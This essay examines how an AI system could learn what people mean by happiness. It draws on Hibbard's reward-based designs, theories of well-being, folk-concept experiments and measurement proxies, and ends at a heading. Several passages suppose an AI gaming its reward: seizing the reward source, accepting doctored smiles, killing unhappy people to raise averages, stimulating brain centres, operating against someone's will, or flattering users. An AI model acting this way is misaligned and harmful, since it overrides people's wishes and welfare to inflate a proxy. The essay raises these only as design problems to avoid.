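# How an AI system could learn what people mean by happiness when they disagree

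## The problem and the terms needed to state it

The idea of building AI systems to serve human happiness goes back at least to 2001, when Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed machines that gain reward when people are happy and lose it when people are unhappy. Reward is a number that a learning system receives after it acts, and training shifts the system towards behaviour that brings more of it. The people who decide how reward is assigned therefore decide, in effect, what the system will pursue.

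In the design Hibbard proposes in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They then build what these machines have learned into a more complex machine as its source of reward. The complex machine also learns to forecast how happy people will be later, and these forecasts count as reward too, along with forecasts of things like health and wealth. Hibbard offered this as an alternative to written rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He argued that rules are ambiguous and that somebody has to judge how they apply, and he disliked the idea of a super-intelligent machine searching them for loopholes as a lawyer might.

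What makes one person happy often conflicts with what makes another happy. Hibbard's 2002 conference paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, briefly proposes that the machine would learn to cope with such conflicts, and with "other ambiguities of human happiness", by simulating human social life in detail. Simulation would also help the machine learn from delayed rewards. Rewards often arrive long after the behaviour that earned them, which makes that behaviour hard to identify, and a model of the world lets the machine work through the consequences in advance. In *FAI and SSSM*, a message to a mailing list, Hibbard (2002) said this was how such machines could reason about long-term happiness.

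Suppose an adult daughter wants to leave a secure job in a tax office to open a bakery, and her father wants her to stay. The machine simulates both futures and perfectly forecasts how happy each person will be on a ten-point scale. If she leaves, she ends up at 9 and he ends up at 2. If she stays, both end up at 5. The average favours leaving (5.5 against 5), while a rule that counts only the less happy person's score favours staying. The forecasts give no reason to choose one rule over the other, and more simulations wouldn't provide one. To learn that one way of resolving a conflict is better than another, the machine needs a signal that ranks them. The reward was supposed to be that signal, but here it consists of a separate score for each person, and the two scores rank the futures in opposite orders. Somebody has to decide how to combine them before any learning can start.

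Hibbard saw part of this. He warned in both papers against rewarding average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. (Three people at 8, 8 and 2 average 6; without the third, the average is 8.) His model was the love of a mother who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. That suggests favouring the father in the example, but it doesn't settle how much of the daughter's happiness the machine may give up for his.

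The closest he comes to an answer is teaching. People would teach the first intelligent machines to balance one person's interests against another's, and the machines would learn well because pleasing a teacher makes a human happy, which brings reward. He therefore wanted the teachers to be "sane people with good will toward other humans". This does supply a signal, but the signal measures the teacher's happiness. If the teacher is pleased when the machine talks the daughter into staying, the machine is rewarded for siding with the teacher's view of the family's quarrel. Other sane and kindly teachers would presumably take the opposite view.

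Hibbard himself made a very similar complaint about a rival design in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He objected that the Singularity Institute, a non-profit working on safe AI, wanted a machine to learn the meaning of its own goal without giving it any values to steer that learning. His own machine starts with values, but none that cover the case where two people's happiness conflicts. In 2004 he revised the scheme so that people's expressions of agreement would train the part that recognises happiness. That may well improve the recognition, but even if everyone agreed on exactly how happy the father and daughter are, the machine would still have no way to choose between them. Hibbard's optimism in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) has the same problem. He points out, correctly, that humans are good at learning what people close to them value, but parents who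 know what each of their children wants still have to decide who gets the bigger bedroom.

### Reward, preference, utility function, proxy

Four terms come up constantly in this area, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A *preference* is a ranking of one outcome above another, which a person shows in choices or statements. The daughter prefers the bakery to the tax office, and she can show this by saying so or by resigning from the tax office. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. If she can rank every pair of outcomes on a finite list, and her rankings never run in a circle, then there is a utility function *u* for which *u*(A) > *u*(B) exactly when she prefers A to B. Only the order of the numbers matters, so giving the bakery 1 and the tax office 0 describes her ranking just as well as giving them 100 and 3. Her numbers therefore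 cannot yet be added to her father's.

Reward differs from both because it is a signal the machine receives, whereas a utility function assigns value to states of the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes this distinction and warns that a system whose only goal is to maximise expected reward may take over the source of the reward. A doctored camera feed of a smiling daughter produces as much reward as a daughter who is really smiling. A utility function defined over the daughter's actual situation would give the doctored feed no value, but someone would have to write that function or get the machine to learn it.

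A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what one really wants. Smiles, tones of voice, ratings out of ten, health and wealth are all proxies for happiness. Everything Hibbard's machine would measure is a proxy. The daughter may smile at customers all day to sell more bread, whether or not she is happy.

### What people mean by "happy"

A proxy can only be judged against the thing it stands in for, and it isn't obvious what that thing is for happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) starts by separating two uses of the word, one for a state of mind and one for a life that goes well for the person living it. There is more than one version of the state of mind, so in practice there are three things to distinguish.

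*Positive affect* means pleasant feelings and moods at a given time. *Life satisfaction* is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. The two can come apart quite badly: philosophers like the example of a suffering artist who is depressed most of the time and wholeheartedly affirms her life anyway, because she doesn't much care about her moods. (Affect has its own complications. Someone in deep distress who keeps herself frantically busy may have mostly pleasant hours, and many people would hesitate to call her happy.)

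The remaining use, *well-being*, covers whatever makes a life go well for the person living it. It can differ from satisfaction as well as from mood. The encyclopedia describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis, because he now looks at it with more gratitude, but who still thinks he is worse off. Calling someone happy in this sense is also a value judgement, which the psychological uses are not. Two people may agree on every fact about Genghis Khan's moods and still disagree about whether he had a happy life, one saying he did because he got what he wanted and the other denying it because he spent his life doing evil.

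People use "happiness" in all these senses. *What does happiness mean?* (2025), from the research group Happier Lives Institute, reports that experiments have found both the emotional sense and the well-being sense among ordinary speakers. The institute also points out that the World Happiness Report ranks countries by life satisfaction, so "World Life Satisfaction Report" would be a more accurate title.

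### Three theories of well-being

Someone who uses "happy" to describe a life that goes well still has to explain what makes it go well. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) sorts the answers into the usual three families of theory, a division it traces to the philosopher Derek Parfit in 1984.

Hedonists identify well-being with the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classic hedonist, measured pleasures by how intense they are and how long they last. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing they weren't real. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels from the inside. Hedonists can reasonably reply that pleasure tends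 to come to people who are absorbed in something else, so an attachment to real achievement may be worth having for the pleasure it brings. That would explain the refusal without making hedonism false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* calls it methodologically unsound to dismiss hedonism on a quick run-through of the thought experiment.

On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. This had a practical appeal for economists, because choices can be observed and used to build utility functions, while pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to compare. But people can want things out of ignorance. Consider an orphan who began training as a monk at a very early age and can now choose to stay, or to work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what the other two lives are like, so he stays. It seems quite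 possible that he would have been better off leaving. The natural fix is to count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. But this makes well-being harder to learn from behaviour, because the monk's choices reveal only the desires he has without that information.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics commonly object that this is elitist, because philosophers have no standing to tell a contented couch potato that his life is going badly. Some list theorists answer by counting a good only when the person also enjoys it or wants it, and others put autonomy on the list. One can also accept the theory and still think it wrong to interfere with him, since believing that something is good for him doesn't by itself justify imposing it.

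Hibbard's proposal borrows from all three families. Its reading of faces and voices fits hedonism, while its forecasts of health and wealth look more like a list theory. When Hibbard compares his machines to democracy, which trusts people to judge their own best interests, he sounds closer to a desire theorist. The choice of theory makes no difference when all three agree, as they often will. They may not agree about the daughter, because the bakery could bring her exhausted mornings and no time for her friends, but also the life she has always wanted.

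### One quarrel, four possible disagreements

So far the father and daughter have had opposed interests. But an observer hears only the father say "you'd be happier if you stayed" and the daughter say "I'd be happier if I left", and the two of them would say the same things in at least four different situations.

They may mean different things by "happier". He is thinking of how her life will have gone by the time she is sixty, while she is thinking of how she feels on Monday mornings, so both could be right. We could check by asking each of them to restate the claim without that word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares disputes of this kind to complaining that an economist's book on banks has nothing in it about rivers. Even after clearing up the words, they may still disagree about whether Monday mornings or the long run should count for more. That is a disagreement about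 what is good for her, which no measurement of her mood will settle. They would have to argue it out, or agree that the decision is hers.

Suppose instead that both of them mean her everyday mood, and he expects her to lie awake worrying about the rent while she expects to feel relieved. Now they disagree about a fact, and evidence can help. They could look at the bakery's likely takings or at how other people felt a year after a similar move. The best evidence would come from her taking six months of unpaid leave to try it. People often phrase factual claims like these as definitions. If the father says "happiness is a steady pay cheque", he is almost certainly talking about what makes people happy, not what happiness is. The guide Happiness and Well-Being warns against confusing the two. A system that took him literally would record a belief about causes, possibly a false one, as the meaning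 of the word.

In the opening case, they agree on both the meaning and the forecast, which is that leaving is good for her and bad for him, perhaps because she pays part of his mortgage. Neither more evidence nor clearer language helps here. Hibbard conceded in 2003 that no behaviour always gives everyone what they want. They might strike a bargain, such as her staying until the mortgage is paid off. If they don't, someone has to apply a rule for weighing his loss against her gain, and the machine has no such rule until someone supplies it.

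The last possibility is that the conflict is mostly inside the daughter. In March, just after a promotion, she told her father that she'd be happier staying, and he is still repeating it. In June, after a week of angry taxpayers, she says the opposite. Some research suggests that people judge their whole lives on the spot, and that things as slight as the weather or finding a dime can sway them, although researchers still dispute how much this matters. If her answers only follow her mood, asking her repeatedly on ordinary days should show which way she leans. But she may have two settled points of view, just as a person can be highly satisfied with life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion without being mistaken either time. If so, she has to think it over and decide, and until she does, there may be no fact about her preference for a machine to find. If she ranks the bakery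 above part-time work, part-time work above the tax office, and the tax office above the bakery, no utility function matches her answers.

This is *underdetermination*, which means that the same evidence fits several incompatible conclusions. If a system mistakes a clash of interests for a factual dispute, it will keep collecting mood data when it needs a rule for resolving the clash. If it mistakes a verbal difference for a clash of interests, it will needlessly sacrifice the father's happiness or the daughter's.

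This gives the work a rough order. A designer has to decide which meaning of happiness the system should learn before choosing what it should observe, since a record of daily moods and a question about one's life as a whole measure different things. The observations will fit more than one reading, so the system then has to infer what each person means from limited evidence. Until it has done that, it makes little sense to ask whether the father's loss and the daughter's gain can be measured on one scale, or which rule to apply when people's happiness conflicts. Discussion, real or simulated, might settle some conflicts better than a fixed rule. The designer also has to stop the system from changing people to fit its measure, for instance by talking the daughter out of ever wanting a bakery. Finally, the designer has to test whether the system has learned what people mean.

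## Deciding which meaning of happiness to learn

Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments to find out what people mean by "happy." They have learned quite a lot, but a designer still has to choose a meaning and can't just let the system learn whatever people already mean by the word.

### Can a contented poisoner be happy?

Psychologists who study happiness mostly define it as a lot of positive affect, little negative affect, and high life satisfaction, whether or not the person behaves well. In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017) tested whether people ordinarily use the word this way. They wrote short stories about people who met all three conditions, and varied how those people behaved. In one story, Sarah, a nurse in a children's hospital, feels good almost every day, rarely feels sad or lonely, and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version,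 this is because she helps sick children by giving them vitamins that taste like gummy bears. In the other, it is because she poisons the children with vitamins containing pesticides, and she likes to think about their deaths as she falls asleep.

The first experiment had two more characters: a janitor who either helps disabled students or steals from students to buy alcohol, and an uncle who either reads to his niece or sexually abuses her. Nearly 600 people took part. About half came from academic mailing lists, and some of those were specialists in happiness research. Some people read one version of a story and others read both. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the character "is happy". The researchers excluded anyone who denied that the character had the three ingredients.

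The table gives average ratings from this experiment and two later ones. "Good" and "bad" refer to how the character behaves, except in the last row. The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What people judged | Good version | Bad version | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is happy", each person reads one version | 6.34 | 5.44 | 0.66 |
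| "Is happy", each person reads both versions | 6.48 | 5.63 | 0.55 |
| "Is happy", second experiment | 6.59 | 5.87 | 0.53 |
| "Feels good", second experiment | 6.60 | 6.57 | 0.04 |
| "Is happy", third experiment | 6.29 | 4.93 | 0.94 |
| "Is happy", third experiment, good or bad circumstances | 6.49 | 6.20 | 0.32 |

Bad behaviour lowered the ratings even when people saw both versions side by side, and it did so for specialists as well as everyone else. When the researchers asked some people whether the character was happy and others whether the character felt good, bad behaviour lowered only the "happy" ratings, which suggests that people weren't just assuming wrongdoers secretly feel worse. When people knew nothing about the character's feelings, both bad behaviour and bad circumstances, such as being very poor or having a terrible job, made them think the character was unhappy. Once they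 learned that the character felt good and was satisfied, the circumstances hardly mattered, but bad behaviour still did.

People may also just dislike crediting a poisoner with anything good. To test this, the researchers showed 125 people a short lecture, based on real studies, about either the benefits of happiness or its drawbacks. The lecture on drawbacks made people think less of happiness, so if this explanation were right, they should have minded less about calling a bad person happy. But they lowered their ratings of her happiness about as much as the other group did.

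Phillips and colleagues conclude that the ordinary concept of happiness is partly moral. They tentatively compare it to the concept of a scientist. A physics professor who runs experiments and develops theories but has no interest in the truth is obviously a scientist, yet people will also say she isn't truly one.

One of their results doesn't fit this well. They described a white supremacist terrorist and a shallow person who lies and uses others to get ahead, both with the three ingredients. People rated the terrorist as happier, at 5.74 against 5.23. If people simply took points off for immorality, he should have been rated lower. The researchers suggest that people may be looking for something like a meaningful life, which a fanatic might seem to have. A system that had learned from the examples of the nurse, the janitor and the uncle would probably have predicted a lower rating for the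 terrorist.

### What the averages hide

In the draft paper *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, the philosophers Kneer and Haybron (2023) disagree with the conclusion. They point out that the immoral characters still average about 5.5 on a scale whose midpoint is 4, so people are calling them happy, only a bit less happy than the good ones. This gives little support to Plato's view that the wicked can't be happy.

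They then went back to the original data and found that about two thirds of the people who read both versions gave both the same rating. For the nurse the figure was about 80%, so morality made the least difference to ratings of the poisoner, who looks like the most striking example.

The average gap between the two versions was 0.85 points. If only a third of people produced that gap, and both calculations cover the same people, they must have marked the immoral character down by about two and a half points on average. A system that learned to match the overall average would lower its happiness ratings slightly for bad behaviour, whereas most people don't lower theirs at all and the rest lower them a lot.

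The people who rated the two versions differently often gave reasons that don't require a moral concept. They wrote that the uncle must have a sick mind or be fighting inner demons, and that the janitor was an alcoholic. The "feels good" question wouldn't necessarily pick this up, because you can accept that a man feels good and still suspect that he is deeply troubled. Haybron had seen signs of this earlier, in several years of informal surveys that he summarises in the blog post *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*. People seemed to take unconscious feelings into account and to want more than a majority of good feelings before they would call someone happy. He describes his methods as primitive, so the surveys deserve only a little weight.

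Kneer and Haybron therefore wrote new stories about wrongs that the character's own society accepted. One compares a slaveholder in the American South in the early 1800s with a doctor of the same period. Both are cheerful and satisfied, and both are "untroubled" and sleep well at night, which makes hidden misery harder to imagine. Of the 164 people in the experiment, about four in five rated the good and bad characters as equally happy, and the bad ones averaged close to 6. The researchers then asked directly whether calling someone happy should imply that she is a good person. Again about four in five said no. (They had just rated the stories, so some may have answered to match.)

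I think Kneer and Haybron are right about most people. But a fifth of their participants said that happiness requires being good, which is too many for a designer to dismiss as noise. Age and gender didn't predict who these people were, and more religious participants were slightly less likely to rate the two characters differently. A system would probably have to ask people which meaning they use.

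The system would also have to choose its question carefully. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *The folk concept of the good life*, gave similar stories to 283 Americans and asked whether each character was happy, was doing well, and was leading a good life. Bad behaviour had a fairly small effect on "happy" (0.36) and "doing well" (0.43), and about a quarter of the participants accounted for it. The effect on "leads a good life" was large (1.02), and most participants showed it. But they still rated the bad characters around the midpoint on that question, so they weren't treating "good life" as a synonym for "morally good life". They seem to have counted both the slaveholder's cruelty and his pleasant evenings.

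People also use "happy" and "doing well" differently, in a way that these stories couldn't show. Kneer and Haybron report that in earlier work, whether people called someone "happy" depended mostly on that person's state of mind, while "doing well" also depended on outside facts, such as whether the person was being deceived. Haybron's informal surveys suggest a similar difference between "happy", which is mainly about psychology, and "happy life", which is closer to well-being. So a person asked "Are you happy?" and "Do you have a happy life?" at the same time may give different answers, and both may be right.

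### Other countries

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English speakers, most of them in the United States, so the findings may not hold in other languages. The preprint of the 2024 article *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* cites the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's argument that many languages may have no equivalent of "good life".

*Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* (Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues, 2016) ranks inner harmony and connectedness with other people first among lay definitions of happiness. The psychologists' three ingredients include neither. Someone can have frequent pleasures and few sorrows without being at peace, and when Kneer and Haybron wanted to convince people that a character was really happy, they described the character as sleeping soundly.

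Countries also differ in how much weight people give to relationships. The review *Relational Well‐Being in Non‐WEIRD Societies* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) describes research in which Japanese participants associated happiness with harmony in relationships, while Americans put more emphasis on self-esteem and personal achievement. The review treats this as a difference of emphasis. Relationships, self-esteem and achievement matter to people everywhere, so a designer can use one theory of happiness for both countries, but with different weights for each.

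A more basic difference is whose happiness a person is describing. The project *Happiness Meanders* collected data in 48 countries between May 2017 and February 2019, and distinguished satisfaction with one's own life from satisfaction with the life of one's family. Psychologists have often found that more individualistic societies are happier. The researchers expect that link to weaken when the questions fit more collectivist ideas of happiness. If they are right, individualistic countries appear happier partly because the usual questions assume an individualist idea of happiness.

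Some people believe that being happy may bring bad consequences. *Psychometric properties of the Arabic Fear of Happiness Scale* examines this belief in a study of Lebanese adults. An AI system that treated such a person's improving mood as purely a success would overlook a concern that is important to her.

### Fixing one meaning for everyone

The simplest option is to pick one meaning and use it for everybody. People can then see what the designer chose and argue about it, and the measurements are at least all of the same thing. Phillips and colleagues defend this practice in science, despite their own findings. They note that economists have a technical definition of preference, and that it would be a mistake to revise it just because ordinary people use the word differently.

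The defence is much weaker for a machine that acts on the definition. Several studies have found that having children doesn't make people happier, in the psychologists' sense. A parent who means something else by "happy" can ignore these findings, but a powerful machine that used the psychologists' definition might discourage people from having children.

The designer would also have to find a single meaning that is safe to pursue. In 2006 Hibbard argued on a mailing list that a machine could safely seek human happiness if, among other things, it recognised people's emotions as accurately as any human and learned what makes each person happy in the long term. Another member, Robin Lee Powell, answered that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on.

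Hibbard (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers* that there is a kind of happiness that isn't drug-induced ecstasy. He was relying on psychologists' distinction between hedonic well-being, which is about pleasure, and eudaimonic well-being, which is about living well (from *eudaimonia*, the Greek word for flourishing). He thought the machine should go by long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. Powell said that the machine could then switch on the "satisfaction centers", or their equivalent.

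Hibbard's reply answers the original objection. If reward depends on life satisfaction, the machine gets no reward for keeping a woman in permanent ecstasy when she no longer forms any view of her life. Powell's second version is harder to answer. Life satisfaction is a judgement, and brains produce judgements as well as pleasures. The brain may have no single centre for such judgements, but a machine much cleverer than we are could presumably find a way to make her sincerely say for the rest of her life that everything is wonderful.

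Looking further ahead makes this worse. Suppose she would rate her life at 7 for the next 41 years if the machine left her alone. If it operated on her against her will, she would rate her life at 0 for one year and at 10 for the forty years after that. The ratings add up to 400 with the operation and 287 without it. Hibbard asked why the machine would do something that Powell could clearly see people would not want. In this example, it would do so because her objections lower her ratings for only one year, and the later ratings more than make up for it. The machine can fully understand that she doesn't want the operation, but that won't stop it unless her present wishes count for something beyond the unhappiness they express.

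Hibbard gave a better answer in his next message, after Powell had brought up the satisfaction centres. Most people, he wrote, wouldn't recognise someone with permanently stimulated pleasure centres as satisfied with her life. They recognise satisfaction in people who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy curious conversation, and the machine would learn to do the same. That would rule out the operation if it left her lying in bed. But the machine would then judge people by what most people think a satisfied life looks like and ignore their own opinions of their lives, so a hermit who is delighted with his solitude would score badly.

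Most people also may not say what Hibbard expects. If "happy" is mainly about what goes on in someone's mind, many might well call the woman happy but deny that she is doing well. This is a guess, since nobody in the experiments above read a story about electrodes. His answer is therefore more promising for a machine that aims at well-being than for one that aims at happiness in the psychological sense. A machine that aims at well-being would need to know whether her work and friendships are real, and it couldn't learn that from a smile or a sincere report of satisfaction.

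### Keeping several meanings apart

A designer can also have the system record mood, life satisfaction and other things as separate quantities instead of picking one meaning. Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* gives this some philosophical support. It argues that well-being has several separable elements: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Hooker rejects the view that these have to be combined before a person becomes any better off. He also leaves living morally off the list, which matches how most of Kneer and Haybron's participants used "doing well".

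Scoring mood and life satisfaction separately keeps information that a single score would lose. Suppose the daughter who wants to open a bakery would average 5 for mood and 9 for life satisfaction there, against 7 and 5 if she stayed at the tax office. Averaging the two gives the bakery 7 and the tax office 6, and someone who saw only those averages wouldn't know that her mood would be lower at the bakery, with its exhausted mornings.

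The trouble is that she still has to decide, and the separate scores favour different jobs. Let *w* be the share of the weight that goes to mood, so that satisfaction gets 1 − *w*. The bakery comes out ahead when

5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) > 7*w* + 5(1 − *w*),

which works out as *w* < 2/3. So the bakery wins unless mood counts for at least twice as much as satisfaction. (This treats a point of mood and a point of satisfaction as the same size, which is already quite an assumption.) It is a useful thing to know, since people who disagree about the exact weight can often agree that it is below two thirds. When one option is better on every measure, they don't need a weight at all. In the remaining cases somebody has to choose *w*, and the obvious candidate is the daughter.

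### Letting each person use their own meaning

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) considers designing a complex formula for well-being and rejects the idea. He says the measure that best respects freedom is to let each human "express their own well-being in their happiness". This suits the evidence well, because if a fifth of people think happiness requires being good and others think first of their families, an AI doesn't need to overrule any of them about their own lives.

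Hibbard doesn't quite follow his own proposal, though. He adds that the expression should be one of long-term life satisfaction, and says that even psychologists who disagree about the definition of well-being are all looking for the causes of that satisfaction. He has therefore already decided what each person's score measures, and someone who cares more about how she feels day to day has no way to say so.

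If people really do choose the meaning, other problems appear. Suppose the father defines his own happiness as how well his family is doing. When the bakery succeeds, both his score and his daughter's go up, and a system that adds them counts her success twice. It also compares a number about one person's moods with a number about a whole family. People's own meanings can be vague, too. Most of us have never had to say whether we mean mood or satisfaction, and someone asked on the spot may make up an answer.

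### Combining the theories

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They add perfectionism to the three familiar theories of well-being. Perfectionism holds that people flourish by developing virtues such as courage and compassion and by using their human capacities well. They would not choose among the four theories, arguing that virtues help people achieve meaningful goals and that achieving those goals brings satisfaction and happiness.

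Combining theories helps because one can rule out mistakes that another would allow. Laukkonen and colleagues mention that users may prefer flattery to the truth. A system that looked only at preferences would flatter them, while one that also valued understanding would have a reason not to. Valuing friendship and learning would also give a system a reason to reject the pleasure-centre machine, since a woman who spends forty years under stimulation has no friends and learns nothing.

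But the argument about virtues and goals describes the easy case, in which all the good things occur together. The daughter has to give up time with her friends to get the life she wants, so a combined theory still needs weights for cases like hers, just as separate measurements do.

The combination also brings in virtue. Most of Kneer and Haybron's participants counted virtue toward whether someone "leads a good life", but not toward whether they are "happy" or "doing well". So the four theories together come closer to what people call a good life than to what they call happiness. A good life may be a fine thing for an AI system to promote, but the designer should be open about that aim, because someone who asks for help becoming happier hasn't necessarily asked for help becoming a better person.

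To avoid paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues want people and communities to decide for themselves what the system should pursue. They contrast guidance a user has authorised with goals somebody else sets for the user. I find this the most convincing part of their proposal, but if the daughter can decide that achievement matters more to her than pleasure, the four theories no longer settle what is good for her. They become more like a list of things she might want to consider before she decides.

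Used this way, the options fit together reasonably well, at least for decisions mainly about one person's life. The system can keep mood, satisfaction and the rest separate and show the daughter where they conflict. It can ask her about things she may have overlooked, such as her friends, and then let her decide how much each one matters. The designer still needs a default for people who never say what they mean by happiness, and life satisfaction is a tolerable one as long as the system isn't allowed to tamper with people's judgement of their own lives. If the daughter thinks it over and still can't say how much her mornings matter, the system should record that she hasn't decided rather than fill in a number for her.

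## Choosing what to observe

A system that keeps the daughter's mood and her life satisfaction apart still has to measure both. Suppose she takes six months off to try the bakery, and an AI system helps her decide whether to carry on. The system could watch her face through a camera above the till or ask her how things are going. It could also track her choices, such as whether she opens on Sundays, and count how often she gives its advice a thumbs-up. These are all proxies, so the designer needs to know what each one measures and what the data would look like if it stopped doing so.

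### Faces and voices

Hibbard wanted to start with facial expressions, and a long tradition supports him. On the classical view, which *When You're Smiling* traces back to Darwin, each emotion has a typical facial configuration. People depart from it for reasons other than the emotion, such as manners or an effort to hide what they feel. If that is right, a good enough detector could identify the emotion despite these departures.

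*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* gives this view partial support. The researchers studied how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 emotionally evocative videos. The average facial response to a video predicted the average feeling it produced remarkably well. But individuals' facial responses varied a lot, and only part of that variation came from differences in what they felt.

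When many people watch the same video, one viewer's poker face and another's exaggerated grin roughly cancel out. In the bakery, the system has only one daughter to observe, so it would have to learn her habits by comparing her face with something else, presumably what she says she feels. Averaging also doesn't remove habits that a whole group shares. Many facial expressions in Japan were more nuanced than those in North America and Europe, so a detector trained mostly on American faces might well underestimate how happy Japanese people are.

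Some feelings may not show in the face. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists joy among the emotions that have a facial expression, and regret, envy and jealousy among those that seem to have no distinctive one. It argues that whether an emotion has an expression depends on what our ancestors gained or lost by showing it to others. A baker gains by showing joy to her customers, but a camera may never pick up her regret at leaving her old colleagues.

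Another problem is that most of the pictures researchers have traditionally used show people posing. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that the field has mixed up three questions: what people's faces do when they feel something, how accurately others can tell the feeling from the face, and how others react to the face whatever the person feels. A posed photograph can show how people react to a smile, but not whether the smiler was happy. This weakens one of Hibbard's safety conditions, that the machine should recognise emotions as accurately as any human, because a machine could agree with human judges about thousands of posed smiles and have learned only what happiness looks like to an onlooker.

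Even professional actors vary in the expressions they use to portray an emotion, as Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) report in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. In their review, *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) stress that people express emotions with their whole bodies and in a context, and that scientists still disagree about how expression works. So Hibbard was sensible to include voices and body language, though they won't help much if the daughter is faking those for her customers too.

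A well-known worry is that an AI system rewarded for smiles would settle for pictures of them. A more ordinary failure, and a fairly easy one to spot, is mistaking a smile for a good mood. If a salesperson's smiles rise and fall with the number of people in the shop while her own reports of her mood stay flat, the camera is measuring salesmanship. Even a camera that read her feelings perfectly would record only positive affect. It would give a suffering artist a low score, though some people might call the artist's life happy.

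### Asking people

The system could instead ask people how satisfied they are. *Life satisfaction and sustainability* quotes the standard life-satisfaction question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The argument for asking is that people are the only experts on how good their present circumstances feel, even though they aren't experts on how a change would affect their future satisfaction. That is a reason to ask the daughter three months into the trial as well as before it.

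The main alternative is the Cantril Ladder, a survey question in which people imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and say which step they are standing on. The question doesn't use the words "happy" or "satisfied". Gallup asks it in more than 140 countries for its World Poll, and the World Happiness Report bases its rankings on the answers.

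Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, studied what people think about when they picture the top of the ladder. They gave each of 1,581 UK adults one of five versions of the ladder question, then asked for short descriptions of what the ends of the scale meant to them. The researchers counted how many of the words about the top end appeared in standard dictionaries of words related to power and money.

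In the original version, 17.3% did. The share fell to about 11% when the researchers removed the ladder, and to 7% when they also removed the words "bottom" and "top". It was lowest, at about 5%, when the top stood for "the most harmonious life". According to a statistical model, the most typical answer to the ladder was "Rich, Network connections, Privileged, Wealthy, Upper class", and the most typical answer to the harmony version was "Peace, Prosperity, Tolerance, Love, Understanding".

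The comparison with and without the ladder is the most reliable of these, because the researchers randomly assigned people to those two versions on the same evening and collected the other three versions a month later. Most of the words about the top of the ladder were unrelated to power or money. People's ladder scores also followed their sense of their own social status more closely than scores on the other versions did. But the researchers measured social status by asking people to place themselves on another ladder, so the shared format may explain some of the difference.

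Nilsson and colleagues also asked people which step of the ladder they would like to be on. Only about a third chose 10, even though it stands for the best possible life for them. The average was 8.4, or 8.9 when the question left out the ladder. The researchers don't have a clear explanation. People may have thought of the top as a life of wealth and status that they didn't particularly want, although most didn't choose 10 on the happiness and harmony versions either. Until the reason is known, a system that maximises the score may push people past where they want to be.

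Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, asked people how they had chosen their answers. About 3,000 Americans each answered one of eight questions, chosen at random, then used sliders to show how much weight they had given different time periods, people and parts of their lives. The median answer was 8 out of 10 for life satisfaction and for happiness, but only 6 for the ladder question. The groups answering each question were similar, so most of that two-point gap presumably comes from the wording.

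Family life, physical health, and income and financial security carried a lot of weight whichever question people answered. When people answered the ladder or life-satisfaction question, they gave income more weight than their mental health and emotional life, but for happiness they weighted the two about equally. They thought mostly about the present, but also about the past and, to a lesser extent, the future. They gave themselves the most weight, then their immediate family, and gave everyone else less weight or none. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, a blog post with the same title as the paper he co-wrote, Kimball says people include "a little of everything".

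This could easily mislead a system during the trial. If the daughter's answer about "these days" covers her last few years at the tax office, three good months of baking will raise it only slightly, and the system may conclude that baking hardly helps. The designer can address this by asking a narrower question. Benjamin and colleagues found that when people rated how happy they were *yesterday*, they considered a period fairly close to the present. Asking about "you and your family" instead of "your personal well-being" shifted people's attention sharply towards their families. So a designer who wants to measure the father's own happiness, rather than his opinion of how the family is doing, can get closer to it by saying so in the question.

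People may not know how they reached an answer, especially since half of them answered in under 13 seconds. The researchers reply that the weights people reported agree fairly well (a correlation of 0.77) with weights that another study estimated from hypothetical choices. They add that anyone who uses happiness surveys already trusts people to report on their inner states. The first reply is better, because the second is equally a reason to distrust both kinds of report.

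A designer can check for wording effects by giving randomly chosen halves of a group different versions of a question. If the answers differ by two points, the score is partly a fact about the question. (People also use the numbers on a scale differently from one another, which matters once anyone compares the daughter's 7 with her father's.)

### Feelings as lived and as remembered

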